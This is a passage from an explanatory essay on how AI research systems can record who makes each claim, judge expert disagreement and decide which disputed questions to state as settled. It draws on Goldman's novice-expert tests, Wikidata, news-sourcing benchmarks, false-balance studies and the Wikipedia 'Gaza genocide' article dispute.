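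The board could not determine the cause. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have been weighing legal risks. The test also measured willingness to write criticism, not accuracy, so a model that won't write a pamphlet about the Thai king might still accurately report what his critics allege. But if the march had taken place in Bangkok, a user who asked for the strongest version of each side's case might well get only one side's.

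Chatbots handle outright falsehoods better than this might suggest. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web search 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, or by actors aligned with them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average, and left it unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT traced the figure and answered that it seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts instead of audited data.

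These conditions were fairly favourable, because all the questions were in English and NewsGuard had already investigated every story. NPR also cites a working paper by the researcher Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A disputed crowd count a few hours after a march is much closer to that situation.

### When the dispute is about a word or a value

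Waight and colleagues put the question "Is China an autocracy?" to the original model and to versions they had retrained. The original model answered yes. After retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy". In a related test that ABC News describes, ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on how you define the word.

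The Chinese reply has a respectable philosophical basis, even if it sounds evasive. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people can reasonably dispute the proper use of certain words, including "democracy" and "art", and always will. Such a word expresses approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently. For democracy, Gallie listed the power of citizens to choose and remove governments, equal access to political office, and active participation in public life. If one person cares most about removing governments and another about participation, they could agree on every fact about a country's elections and still disagree about how democratic it is, and more expertise in the facts would not settle the disagreement.

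However, Gallie's idea is easy to abuse. A word can have clear cases even when its boundaries are disputed. Chinese citizens can't vote their national government out of office, so anyone who calls China a democracy has to give little or no weight to voters' ability to remove their government. A system can state this without first settling what democracy is, by breaking the category into separate questions and answering the factual ones.

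"Riot" fits Gallie's account only loosely, because he had in mind terms of praise that people compete to exemplify. But like those terms, it combines facts with a judgement. The police can supply evidence of how much violence there was, but their rank as a source doesn't entitle them to settle that judgement.

Pure value judgements are even further outside any expert's competence. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but nobody can work out from that estimate alone whether preventing them is worth the lost lessons. Americans disagree about how far scientists should go beyond such estimates. In a Pew survey reported in Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024), 51% wanted scientists to take an active role in public debates about policy on scientific issues, while 48% wanted them to stick to establishing facts.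 Among Democrats, 67% favoured the active role, compared with 35% of Republicans.

Experts can still correct the factual mistakes behind a value judgement, such as a greatly inflated estimate of what the marchers' demands would cost, but whether to accept the true cost is for everyone to decide.

### How to choose between experts without being one

Although rank is a poor guide, a person who can't judge the evidence directly can still assess the experts. Goldman's paper sets out five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests, and their past record.

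Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments because they usually can't tell whether the premises are true. Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other instead. If one answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence of greater expertise, although a well-coached speaker can fake it. Credentials are a form of agreement, since they show that established experts accepted the newcomer's training.

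The number of experts on each side seems the simplest guide, and Goldman shows why it can mislead. Suppose one source, X, reports a claim *H*. The report is evidence for *H* to the extent that X would be more likely to make it if *H* were true. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

*P*(X reports *H*, if *H* is true) / *P*(X reports *H*, if *H* is false)

If a second source, Y, then reports the same thing, the new strength is the old ratio multiplied by

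*P*(Y reports *H*, given that X has and *H* is true) / *P*(Y reports *H*, given that X has and *H* is false)

A blind follower repeats X whether X is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1. The second ratio is therefore 1, and multiplying by it changes nothing. A follower who repeats X only 40% of the time also adds no evidence, provided that the chance is 40% whether *H* is true or false.

For the march, suppose the police would report 40,000 with a probability of 0.6 if the figure were roughly right and 0.3 if it were not. Their report has a strength of 0.6/0.3, or 2, which turns even odds into a probability of 67%. If a newspaper prints nine out of ten police statements, whether true or false, its repeating the figure multiplies the strength by 0.9/0.9, so the probability stays at 67%, even if three such newspapers print it. Suppose another newspaper sends its own reporter to count,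 and would print the police figure with a probability of 0.9 if it were right and 0.3 if it were wrong. If this newspaper prints the figure, the strength triples to 6 and the probability rises to 86%.

A source can also add evidence by checking another source's claim. If a journalist takes the police figure, looks for objections that the police never considered and finds that none of them holds up, the journalist's agreement is some evidence for the figure, provided the journalist would have noticed a mistake.

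In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One case that causes trouble for the principle is a newspaper that has stopped printing figures from several unreliable police forces but still prints those from another force. The newspaper's choice is some evidence that this force is honest. But that evidence concerns the force's general reliability, and a second newspaper that copied the first one's choice would not add to it. Goldman's warning is the safer default for a system facing dozens of copies of one press release.

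Goldman thinks experts' past records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will cross Santa Fe, but anyone standing there on the day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such answers right must have knowledge or methods that others lack. Novices can then extend some trust to the people this expert trains or recommends. Crowd counters can build a record in a similar way by estimating attendance at ticketed events, where ticket sales provide a check.

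Goldman rightly calls the outcome of the paper "decidedly mixed". Experts' track records are often unavailable, a whole field can share a bias, and it can take some expertise to judge whether an expert's track record is relevant. But the tests do allow a more limited use of authority. A system can defer to a source on a particular claim if the source has expertise that covers the claim, reached its view independently, has no stake in the answer, and has been right about similar things before.

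The university team could well qualify as an authority on the size of the march, unless it depends on the ministry for its funding. The police might qualify as an authority on the number of people they charged, because court records would show if their figure was false. Neither is an authority on whether the cause was just.

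## Recording each claim with its source and the source's perspective

A system can defer to the university on the size of the march, and to the police on the number of people they charged, only if it has recorded who made each claim, how they know and what they stand to gain. Perspective annotation means recording that information for every claim, including claims the system may later reject.

### The procedure

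The system first splits each document into claims. Suppose one of the newspapers wrote that police put the crowd at 40,000 and that the ministry described the event as a riot. The crowd estimate and the label "riot" come from different speakers, so the system creates two records.

The system then identifies who made each claim, rather than who printed it, and traces the claim to its original source. For the figure of 40,000, it fetches the police statement, because the newspaper may have left out a qualification, such as that officers made the estimate as the march set off. If the system can't find the statement, it should record that it has the figure only from a newspaper.

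The record also needs the speaker's affiliation and interest, the type of evidence, the date the speaker made the claim, and the time the claim describes. Without the time described, a program could mistake the university's later count for an update of the police count.

Finally, the system groups the claims that answer the same question and marks whether they support or contradict each other. Comparing every pair of *n* claims takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Six documents about the march would need 15, but merging the newspapers' repetitions of the police claim with the original leaves three claims and three comparisons.

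The finished record for attendance might look like this:

| | Police | Organisers | University team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 40,000 people | 150,000 people | 65,000 people |
| First source | Police statement | Organisers' statement | The team's own study |
| Repeated by | Three newspapers | None found | None found |
| Affiliation | Answer to the ministry | Called the march | University |
| Interest | Fired the tear gas; a low count suits the ministry | A high count suggests wide support | None known; funder not stated |
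| Evidence | Method not stated | Method not stated | Aerial photographs |
| Period covered | Not stated | Not stated | Busiest moment |
| Date of claim | Evening of the march | Evening of the march | A few days later |
| Conflict | With both others, unless it covers only the start | With both others, unless it covers the whole day | With both others, subject to the same doubts |

The newspapers have no column because they didn't count anyone. They remain in the record because a reader may want to know which papers printed only the police figure. A newspaper that sent a reporter to count would get a column.

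The system can also use the entries marked "not stated" to decide what to search for next, such as whether the organisers counted everyone who joined during the day. An empty cell would not show whether the system had looked for the information.

The dispute over "riot" needs a separate group of records. In those records, the evidence field should list the events each speaker cites and, if possible, how much violence they think makes an event a riot.

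### Databases that keep rival claims

Wikidata, a public database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, lets conflicting values coexist by design. In *Wikidata*, a paper written as work on the project began, Vrandečić planned for the database to hold references for facts instead of the facts themselves, and expected some of its contents to contradict each other.

A basic Wikidata statement consists of an item, a property and a value, such as Rome, population, 2,651,040. Editors can add references for the source and qualifiers for context. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) uses the example of a per capita income of 31,800 New Zealand dollars for a place called Albany. One qualifier gives the 2018 census as the support for the figure, and another gives the year. Other qualifiers record the method behind a value and who disputes it. An editor could therefore enter all three counts of the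 march, each with its source, method and date.

Each value also has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. According to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, references show where a value comes from, while ranks show which value editors collectively consider most correct. Editors are not supposed to use ranks to promote their own side of a dispute.

A program that reads the data can lose the attribution, because the simplest kind of query returns only the values with the best available rank, without their qualifiers or references. If an editor marked 65,000 as preferred, the query would return that number alone, though the other two would remain in the database. If all three had the normal rank, it would return three numbers with no indication of who reported them. An AI research system that stored complete records could still lose the attribution if it passed only the values to the model that writes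 the report.

Editors also make little use of these tools. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* (Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues, 2024) found that only 0.4% of visual artworks in Wikidata had a recorded debate about who made them, compared with 8.5% in a specialist Dutch catalogue. The two collections contain different works, which may explain part of the gap, but the paper suggests that Wikidata's procedures are too difficult and ambiguous. Editors in the sample had given 588 different reasons for deprecating statements, and the terms for uncertainty overlapped, with separate entries for "allegation" and "allegedly". An AI research system would probably do better with a short, fixed list of evidence types and a separate space for explanation.

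References are more common. *RQSS*, by Hosseini Beghaeiraveri, Gray and McNeill, reports that more than 73% of Wikidata's statements have at least one. The remaining statements, up to 27%, can't be traced to a source from the record.

A nanopublication is a single claim published with its provenance and with information about the nanopublication itself, such as who created it and when. Scientists began developing the format around 2010. For the university's count, the provenance would name the team and its photographs, and the information about the nanopublication would name the person or program that wrote the record. If the record credited the university's figure to the police, a reader could see who had made the mistake.

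Wikidata's editors have to share one set of ranks, but a scientist who disagrees with a nanopublication can publish another. The format suits claims such as a link between a gene and a disease, and it would also work well for a crowd count. It would be less helpful for describing an event as a "riot", because two people could publish the same formal statement and mean different things by it.

### Finding who makes a claim

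People wrote most of the records in these databases or imported them from organised collections, but an AI research system has to extract its records from ordinary prose. *FACTAPPEAL* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2026) measures how well language models do part of this job. The researchers and an assistant labelled 3,226 sentences from English-language news articles published between 2020 and 2022. They marked each factual statement and any source the sentence offered as a reason to believe it.

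They classified sources by whether they had direct contact with the event and whether they were people. A marcher would be an active participant, a bystander a witness, and a photograph of the crowd direct evidence. The police would be officials, who are participants with legal or political power over the events. Sources without direct contact are experts, expert documents or news reports. The university team would be an expert and the three newspapers news reports.

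A sentence can contain a chain of sources. In one example, the brother of a missing crew member spoke to an Argentine television channel, according to the Associated Press. A system that recorded only the Associated Press would omit the brother, the original source. But factual statements that named no source were nearly twice as common in the dataset as those that named one, although some of their sources may have appeared in neighbouring sentences, which the researchers did not label.

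The best model, a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that the researchers had trained for the task, had an average F1 score of 0.73 across 18 kinds of label. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. The model was better at finding the words that name a source (0.84) than at identifying the source's relationship to the event (0.71 for officials, 0.62 for experts and 0.54 for active participants). Larger models may well do better, but the researchers didn't test any.

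The dataset also doesn't link each source to its claim. If a newspaper wrote that police counted 40,000 people at a march and organisers counted 150,000, the labels would mark two sources and two claims but not which source made which claim. Perspective annotation requires that link and a record of value judgements, such as whether the march's cause was just. Mor-Lan and colleagues left out value judgements because they studied only factual claims.

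### Marking where sources disagree

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, built a fact-checking system that reports disagreement alongside its verdict. For each claim, the system writes a contrasting version and searches for both, since a search for the claim alone may find mostly supporting evidence. Searching for both usually improved accuracy by 2% to 10% in relative terms. Some of the contrasting versions are odd, however. For a claim that low birth weight causes 5% of perinatal deaths, the system searches for the claim that it does not cause the other 95%, which means the same thing.

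The system searches Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google separately. A language model gives a verdict on the evidence from each, and the system measures its confidence as

confidence = log *P*(chosen verdict)

Biswas and Uzuner treat similar scores as a sign of agreement and widely spread scores as a sign of disagreement, but the scores are informative only alongside the verdicts. If the model chooses "supported" with a probability of 0.9 after reading Wikipedia and "refuted" with a probability of 0.9 after reading Google, both scores are log 0.9, or about −0.105, even though the verdicts are opposite. Biswas and Uzuner also group claims by how many of the three searches led to the same verdict. The models tended to be most confident when all three agreed and least confident when none did, though the pattern was weaker for political claims than for scientific ones.

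Combining evidence from Google, Wikipedia and PubMed often helped. On a set of disputed social and political claims, it raised the largest Llama model's accuracy from 44.4% with Google alone to 57.4%. But on LIAR, a collection of political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, all five models were less accurate with the combined evidence than with Google alone. The same Llama model fell from 41.5% to 32.0%. This may be because Google finds fact-checks of the same statements, while Wikipedia and PubMed add largely irrelevant material.

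For the march, the more serious problem is that Wikipedia, PubMed and Google are places to search, not sources of a crowd count. Google would return counts from the police, the organisers and the university together, and the model would reduce them to one verdict. If the other two searches found nothing about the march, the system would miss the dispute. A perspective record therefore has to compare the speakers who made the claims instead of the tools used to find them.

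### Labels that people can check and labels they infer

The entries for affiliation and interest are perspective labels, which briefly describe a source's standpoint. Some labels record facts that anyone with access to company registers, accounts and laws can check, such as who owns a newspaper, who paid for a study, or whether a minister can dismiss an editor. Others, such as "left-leaning", depend on someone reading the coverage and judging it.

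Even a checkable label can mislead if it combines funding with control. The BBC and the Chinese news agency Xinhua are both publicly funded, the BBC through a licence fee and Xinhua by the state, but the Communist Party directs Xinhua's coverage, while British ministers do not direct the BBC's. A government can also influence a private newspaper by threatening to stop advertising in it. Funding and control therefore need separate fields, with dates because owners and laws change.

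The American left-right scale works poorly in other countries because it groups opinions that don't go together there. In Chinese politics, "the left" usually means people who defend Mao's legacy and state control of the economy, while liberals who want competitive elections are on "the right". In Taiwan, the two largest parties are divided mainly over relations with China. British Conservative governments have run a tax-funded health service for decades, a policy that many Americans would place on the left.

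For the march, recording that a newspaper's owner sells equipment to the police would be more informative than calling the newspaper left-leaning. Readers could tell which side a left-leaning newspaper favoured only if they knew the country, the party in power and the marchers' cause. Labelling each source's perspective can also help a system detect that its sources all come from one side.

People also tend to disagree along political lines about which way a source leans. Committed supporters on both sides tend to see the same coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Clear rules can help, but the FactAppeal results suggest that even simpler labels are hard to apply consistently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two annotators was 0.93 for witnesses but 0.73 for active participants. These figures are rough because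 each comes from only about 20 labelled words.

Errors in political labels carry over into research that uses them. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues used news articles from 2024 labelled as left or right, and found that language models tend to cite left-leaning sources. If too many moderate outlets were labelled left, the measured bias would change even if the models cited the same pages. With only two labels, a mildly partisan newspaper also gets the same label as a party mouthpiece on the same side.

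An alternative is to describe how an outlet supports its claims. *You're Not Gonna Believe This* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) applied the FactAppeal model to about 476,000 articles from CNN and Fox News. It compared same-day articles with closely matching headlines to separate reporting style from choice of subject. Even when both outlets covered the same event, CNN cited experts, expert documents and officials more often, while Fox News relied more on other news reports and direct evidence such as photographs.

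The labels came from a model that makes many mistakes, so small differences should be read with caution. But the finding implies that a ranking system that always preferred experts and officials could favour CNN's account of an event over Fox's, even if it contained no political labels.

### How labels change a model's judgement

Stating who wrote a text can also change how a model judges its content. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models each write 50 short statements on each of 24 subjects, from healthcare to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with all 4,800 statements, once with no author given and once with each of nine attributed authors, including "a person", people from China, France and the US, and several AI models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

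Average agreement was above 90% for almost every combination of writer and rater when no author was named. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered average agreement for all four models. On international politics, it fell by 24.4 percentage points for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 14.2 for Grok 2 and by 2.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

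The differences were larger in some individual cases. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should follow the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 rated a case for universal public healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the argument did not match the American system.

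Germani and Spitale conclude that the models associated people with their government's position and gave lower scores to statements that departed from it. The examples fit this conclusion, although a model's explanation may not reveal what produced its score. The effect varied by subject. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek gave slightly higher agreement scores to statements attributed to Chinese people.

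This is a problem for perspective annotation, which places affiliations beside claims for a model to read, but it isn't a good reason to remove the affiliations. The nationalities in the experiment were invented and irrelevant to the text, whereas the police's role in the march is relevant to their count. But "a person from China" is a poor perspective label, because the model may guess a standpoint from the nationality. "Employed by the Chinese foreign ministry" would give a specific interest that someone could check.

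A system could also have the model compare claims before showing it who made them. The model can detect that 40,000 and 65,000 differ without being told that the police gave the first figure. It would then need the names to assess whether the sources were independent. Developers could test the comparison by swapping the names and checking whether the marks for support and conflict changed.

### Who decides what the labels say

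One objection is that whoever writes the labels becomes a new authority. They have to decide how hard to look for the university's interest before entering "none known". They also have to decide what to include, and a true label can be unfair. Describing an organiser as "arrested in 2019" would be misleading if a court had later acquitted them. Labelling the people who write the labels wouldn't solve this, because someone would have to write those labels too.

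People can inspect a label and contest it, which they can't do with a trust score hidden inside a program. In April 2023, Twitter labelled the American public broadcaster NPR "state-affiliated media", a label it also used for Russian and Chinese state outlets. NPR objected that it was editorially independent and received little of its money from the federal government. Within days, Twitter changed the label to "government-funded media". NPR rejected that too and stopped posting, so a public dispute doesn't guarantee a label that everyone accepts. But if Twitter had instead secretly shown NPR's posts to fewer people, NPR would have had no specific claim to rebut.

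A label is hard to challenge unless the record shows who chose it and why. In a random sample of Wikidata entries, Di Pasquale and colleagues found that editors had given a reason for only 1.2% of deprecated statements. For the rest, readers could see that editors had rejected the statement, but not why. Labels that an AI research system writes for a single user may be even harder to challenge, because nobody else sees them. The system's developers could reduce the problem by publishing the labels for frequently used sources, with the evidence for each and a way to request corrections.

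They would also have to fill in the same fields for every party. A record that listed the organisers' interest in a high count but left the police's interest blank would favour the police, even if every entry were true.

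## Deciding which claims to settle and which to attribute

A system with a complete record of who made each claim could attribute every sentence it writes, but attributing a fact that nobody doubts makes it look like an opinion. If a report said that, according to the newspapers, a march took place on a Saturday, readers would wonder who denies it. The system therefore needs a rule for deciding which claims to state outright.

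It is a mistake to write "Police dispersed a riot" when whether the event was a riot is still an open question. It is also a mistake to write "Experts are divided over whether vaccines cause autism," because large studies have answered that question about as well as studies can.

### False balance

False balance means presenting two sides as more equally supported than the evidence warrants. Reporters usually do this while trying to be fair. A reporter without the time or training to judge a technical argument can quote one person from each side, which makes it hard to accuse the newspaper of bias.

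The classic study is *Balance as Bias* (2004), in which Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of a random sample of 636 articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution. By 2001 the UN's climate panel had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming over the previous 50 years.

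The date of an article matters, though. In 1990 the same panel expected that scientists would need another decade or more to detect the effect of added greenhouse gases unequivocally, so some of the early balanced coverage was fair. Newspapers have also changed since then. A 2021 follow-up, co-written by Maxwell Boykoff, found that about 90% of nearly 5,000 articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019 represented the human role accurately. But a research system can still retrieve the older articles. If it only counts how many documents take each side, it may report a division among scientists that ended long ago, and experiments suggest that such reports affect what readers believe.

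Some disputes look open because someone has paid to prolong them. In January 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer accumulated, American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to fund research into the question. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 internal memo: "Doubt is our product." Smokers would have a reason to keep smoking for as long as the argument continued, so the companies did not need to win it.

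A perspective record helps expose manufactured disputes. If most of the dissenting studies trace back to one industry's funding, and the dissent appears in advertisements and opinion columns but rarely in the field's journals, a system has good reason to doubt that the question is open. But it shouldn't treat funding as proof. Governments often dismiss real protests as foreign-funded, and a system that was too quick to call disputes manufactured would help them do so.

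Journalists have also treated open questions as settled. In February 2020 the Washington Post described a theory linking the coronavirus to a laboratory in Wuhan as a "debunked" "conspiracy theory". In 2021 it removed both terms from the article because nobody had determined where the virus came from.

### Three tests of whether a question is open

Teachers face the same choice when they decide whether to teach something as settled or to present the rival views and let the class argue. In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), the philosopher of education Michael Hand compared three tests for deciding which topics to treat each way.

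The disagreement test counts a question as open if a substantial number of people disagree about it. This is the easiest test for a machine to apply, because the machine only has to find documents that contradict each other. But the test would count the Earth's shape as an open question if enough people believed the Earth was flat, and it would have let tobacco companies keep the harms of smoking an open question by paying people to dispute them. It also fails where a government imprisons its critics, because the documents there may all agree.

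Under the evidence test, which Hand defends, a question is open only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. Hand took the idea from the earlier philosopher Robert Dearden. The argument for it is that education should teach people to believe things for good reasons, and a teacher who presents a settled question as open misrepresents those reasons. The test covers moral questions as well as factual ones. In a 2007 paper, Hand argued that all the arguments that homosexuality is wrong fail, so teachers should not present its morality as controversial.

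Under the values test, a question is open if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal basic rights and the rule of law, do not settle it. A state school may therefore teach that racial discrimination is wrong, but should not tell pupils how high taxes ought to be. The test is meant to keep the state from taking sides where its citizens are entitled to differ.

Hand's critics mostly accept that evidence matters but doubt that it is enough. In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy argue that teachers should also ask whether a policy question is being actively debated in politics, for example in elections, courts and legislatures. A teacher who treated such a question as settled because of a philosophical argument would leave pupils unprepared for a debate they will have to join as citizens. Bryan Warnick and D. Spencer Smith (2014) look for a middle course,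 in which a teacher says which view seems better supported but continues to take the others seriously.

That middle course suits a written report well, because a system can state a claim as settled and still record who rejects it.

A more practical difficulty is that someone has to judge what is reasonable. A system that can't assess the evidence will look at whether experts agree instead, so it must also decide who the experts are and whether they reached their views independently. The evidence test is still the right one for factual claims, but a system often has to apply it by relying on experts' assessments.

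### The tests applied to the march

The three tests give different results for the four disputes about the march.

| Dispute | Do people disagree? | Does the evidence leave it open? | Do public values leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the crowd | Yes | Only partly, once the photographs are available | Values have no bearing on it |
| Whether stones or tear gas came first | Yes | Yes, unless a recording turns up | Values have no bearing on it |
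| "Riot" or "peaceful protest" | Yes | The events may be clear, but the word is not | Mostly |
| Whether the cause is just | Yes | Often | It depends on the cause |

The disagreement test marks everything as open, so a system that used it alone would attribute every claim and never settle one.

The evidence test does better on the size of the crowd. If the photographs show marchers walking freely along the whole route, the crowd was not dense enough for the organisers' figure of 150,000 to be a reasonable estimate of the peak, though the total for the whole day remains open. The system should state that about 65,000 people were present at the peak, explain how the university team counted them, and report the other figures with their sources.

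The order of events remains unsettled unless a recording turns up, so the system should put a date on its answer and check again if someone returns to the question.

Taken literally, the values test would make the crowd count an open question, since no democratic principle implies a number. The test is useful only after the factual questions have been separated out. It helps somewhat with "riot", because the right to peaceful assembly rules out using the word for every unwelcome march, but it doesn't determine how much violence makes a protest a riot. If a court later convicted some of the marchers of riot, the system could state the convictions as fact and still attribute the word "riot" when describing the event as a whole.

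Whether the cause was just depends on what the marchers wanted. Democratic values are compatible with either side of a dispute over lower rents, but not with taking the vote away from a religious minority, so it would be strange for a report to treat that demand even-handedly. AI companies, though, also sell their systems in countries whose governments reject liberal democracy. Developers can't find values that everyone shares, so they have to choose a set and admit that they chose it.

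A workable rule would treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely, then use the evidence test to decide factual claims and the values test for the rest. It has to be applied to each claim separately, because a topic that people call "controversial" usually contains many uncontroversial claims.

### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's editors handle this problem with a written rule, the neutral point of view policy. It became the English edition's first policy in February 2001, according to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026). The policy requires articles to represent fairly, and in proportion, all the significant views that reliable sources have published.

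The policy forbids editors to state opinions or seriously contested assertions as facts, or to state facts as opinions. Editors should write that the sky is blue without attributing the claim to a source.

The policy offers two remedies for a loaded statement. An editor who wants to write that someone is the best baseball player can name the commentators who think so, or replace the judgement with a fact, such as the player's batting average. The second remedy is often better for AI reports too. For a report about a march, "Eleven people needed hospital treatment" is more informative than "the ministry called the march violent".

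A view's weight depends on how common it is in reliable sources, not on how many editors or members of the public hold it. Views held by the smallest minorities appear only in articles about those views. In effect, the policy is a disagreement test that counts only reliable sources. This excludes the flat-Earth view, but it brings back the problem of ranking, because editors must first agree on which sources are reliable.

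How strictly Wikipedia editors apply neutrality also varies between languages. Many of the smaller Wikipedias have no written neutrality policy, or only link to another edition's. In June 2026, Risker presented a short common standard for all of them, all of which was already in the English policy. One commenter expected little to change, because each edition would still interpret the standard through its own consensus, which often amounts to a vote.

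### The dispute over the "Gaza genocide" article

In late 2025 the policy failed to produce agreement about the politically contested word "genocide". A Wikipedia editor created an article called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" in December 2023, and other editors renamed it "Gaza genocide" in 2024. By November 2025 its first sentence described the genocide, without attribution, as Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction" of the Palestinian people in Gaza.

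On 2 November 2025 Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, objected on the discussion page of its Gaza genocide article. He argued that the claim of genocide was "highly contested" and that stating it in Wikipedia's own voice broke the neutrality policy, which no consensus of editors can override. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* reports that he proposed opening with a sentence saying that governments, campaign groups and legal bodies have either called Israel's actions genocide or rejected the description. He also asked editors to separate the facts about conduct and casualties from the legal label.

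The following month, Wales told GZERO Media (2025), a company that covers international politics, that dropping the attribution and taking a side would require near unanimity "within the community". He did not make clear whose community he meant. He added that no major news organisation, including Reuters and the BBC, used the word in its own voice to describe Gaza, and worried that readers of goodwill would lose trust in Wikipedia.

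The editors who defended the article also appealed to the policy, arguing that if weight depends on reliable sources, scholars count for more than governments. Another editor, Stuart Marshall, had ruled on those grounds in September 2024, when closing a debate about whether Gaza belonged in a separate "List of genocides". According to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Add “Gaza Genocide” to “List of Genocides” Article* (2024), Marshall found "a clear predominance of academics" who called it genocide and set aside the argument that only the UN or an international court could decide. Supporters also pointed out that the list already included the Rohingya and Darfur cases, which are also controversial.

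The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, describes the replies to Wales in a draft. Wales feared that the draft could misrepresent the views expressed, though it quotes from a public page. One editor asked why Wikipedia should give UN bodies and human rights scholars the same weight as openly partisan governments and commentators. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands." Another editor said that the wording came out of dozens of hours of debate.

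The editors are right that an accused government's denial shouldn't keep a question open on its own. Almost every government accused of genocide denies it, and under a rule of near unanimity that denial would often be enough to keep the question open. But the editors' own rule depends on a count of scholars, and critics told Jewish Journal that the survey used in the debate was padded. It included a newspaper opinion piece by a sociologist and an interview that an international relations professor gave to Turkey's state news agency. One editor who thought Marshall had handled the closing properly still doubted that the sources were strong enough to justify dropping the attribution.

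Part of the argument arose because people were answering different questions. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Some scholars use broader definitions. In April 2024, editors had removed the Convention's definition from the criteria for their list, leaving only recognition "in significant scholarship". People who wanted to wait for the International Court of Justice were asking whether Israel had broken the Convention, while those who counted scholars were asking what researchers call the events. Both groups could be right about their own question.

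Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, makes a more general criticism in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, where he asks whether a consensus can be neutral if it stands for a single controversial position and needs enforcement. The need for enforcement proves little, since editors also have to enforce the consensus that the Earth is round. The more serious charge is that the editors' consensus can differ from opinion outside Wikipedia.

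Wales did not get the change. The page was still closed to most editing in mid-December 2025, and in November 2026 the article's first sentence still described the genocide as fact. Later in the introduction, the article reported that Israel and its supporters reject the term and that some academics and countries challenge it.

An AI research system could avoid choosing between the two versions by reporting that a UN commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars have concluded that Israel committed genocide, that Israel's government and some scholars reject this, and that South Africa's case at the International Court of Justice is still pending. A reader can check each part of that answer. It would not satisfy people who consider the matter settled, but it also doesn't suggest that the two sides have equal support among scholars. A system that copied Wikipedia's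 first sentence would instead repeat the position of the side that won an editing dispute. This is a real risk because AI chatbots get much of their information from Wikipedia, as Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) notes.

The same episode produced a disagreement that needed no attribution. Several news outlets reported that Wales had locked the article. Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones (2025) explain in *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* that an administrator, ScottishFinnishRadish, had locked it on 28 October, five days before Wales joined the discussion. Gizmodo corrected its story. A system that found both versions should name the administrator rather than write that sources differ.

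### Rules that AI developers have written

AI companies now publish their own rules, which are shorter than Wikipedia's. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, the assistant should "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. NPR quotes this from the version current in the summer of 2026. This guidance works well for vaccines but offers little help in deciding whether a march is just, because there is no scientific support to compare.

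The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 comes closer to the evidence test. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that the company designs Claude "to note when claims are disputed". Neither company's rule gives a procedure for the hard part, which is deciding whether a dispute is genuine. Developers also test their models for political neutrality, but treating two sides alike is a different skill from recognising whether a question has two sides.

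### Whether models can tell the types of conflict apart

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models recognise the kind of disagreement in a set of search results and respond suitably. Its benchmark, CONFLICTS, contains 458 questions, averaging about nine search results each. Two annotators with linguistic training read the results for each question, labelled the kind of conflict and discussed their differences. A third then reviewed the label.

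The researchers define five types, each with an appropriate kind of answer:

- If there is no conflict, the model should answer directly, without adding doubt or alternative views.
- If the sources give complementary information, the model should combine it without presenting a debate. Whether public transport is faster than driving, for example, depends on the city.
- If opinions or research findings conflict, the model should describe the debate neutrally.
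- If some of the information is outdated, the model should give the latest answer, and may mention the older ones.
- If a source contains misinformation, the model should ignore it.

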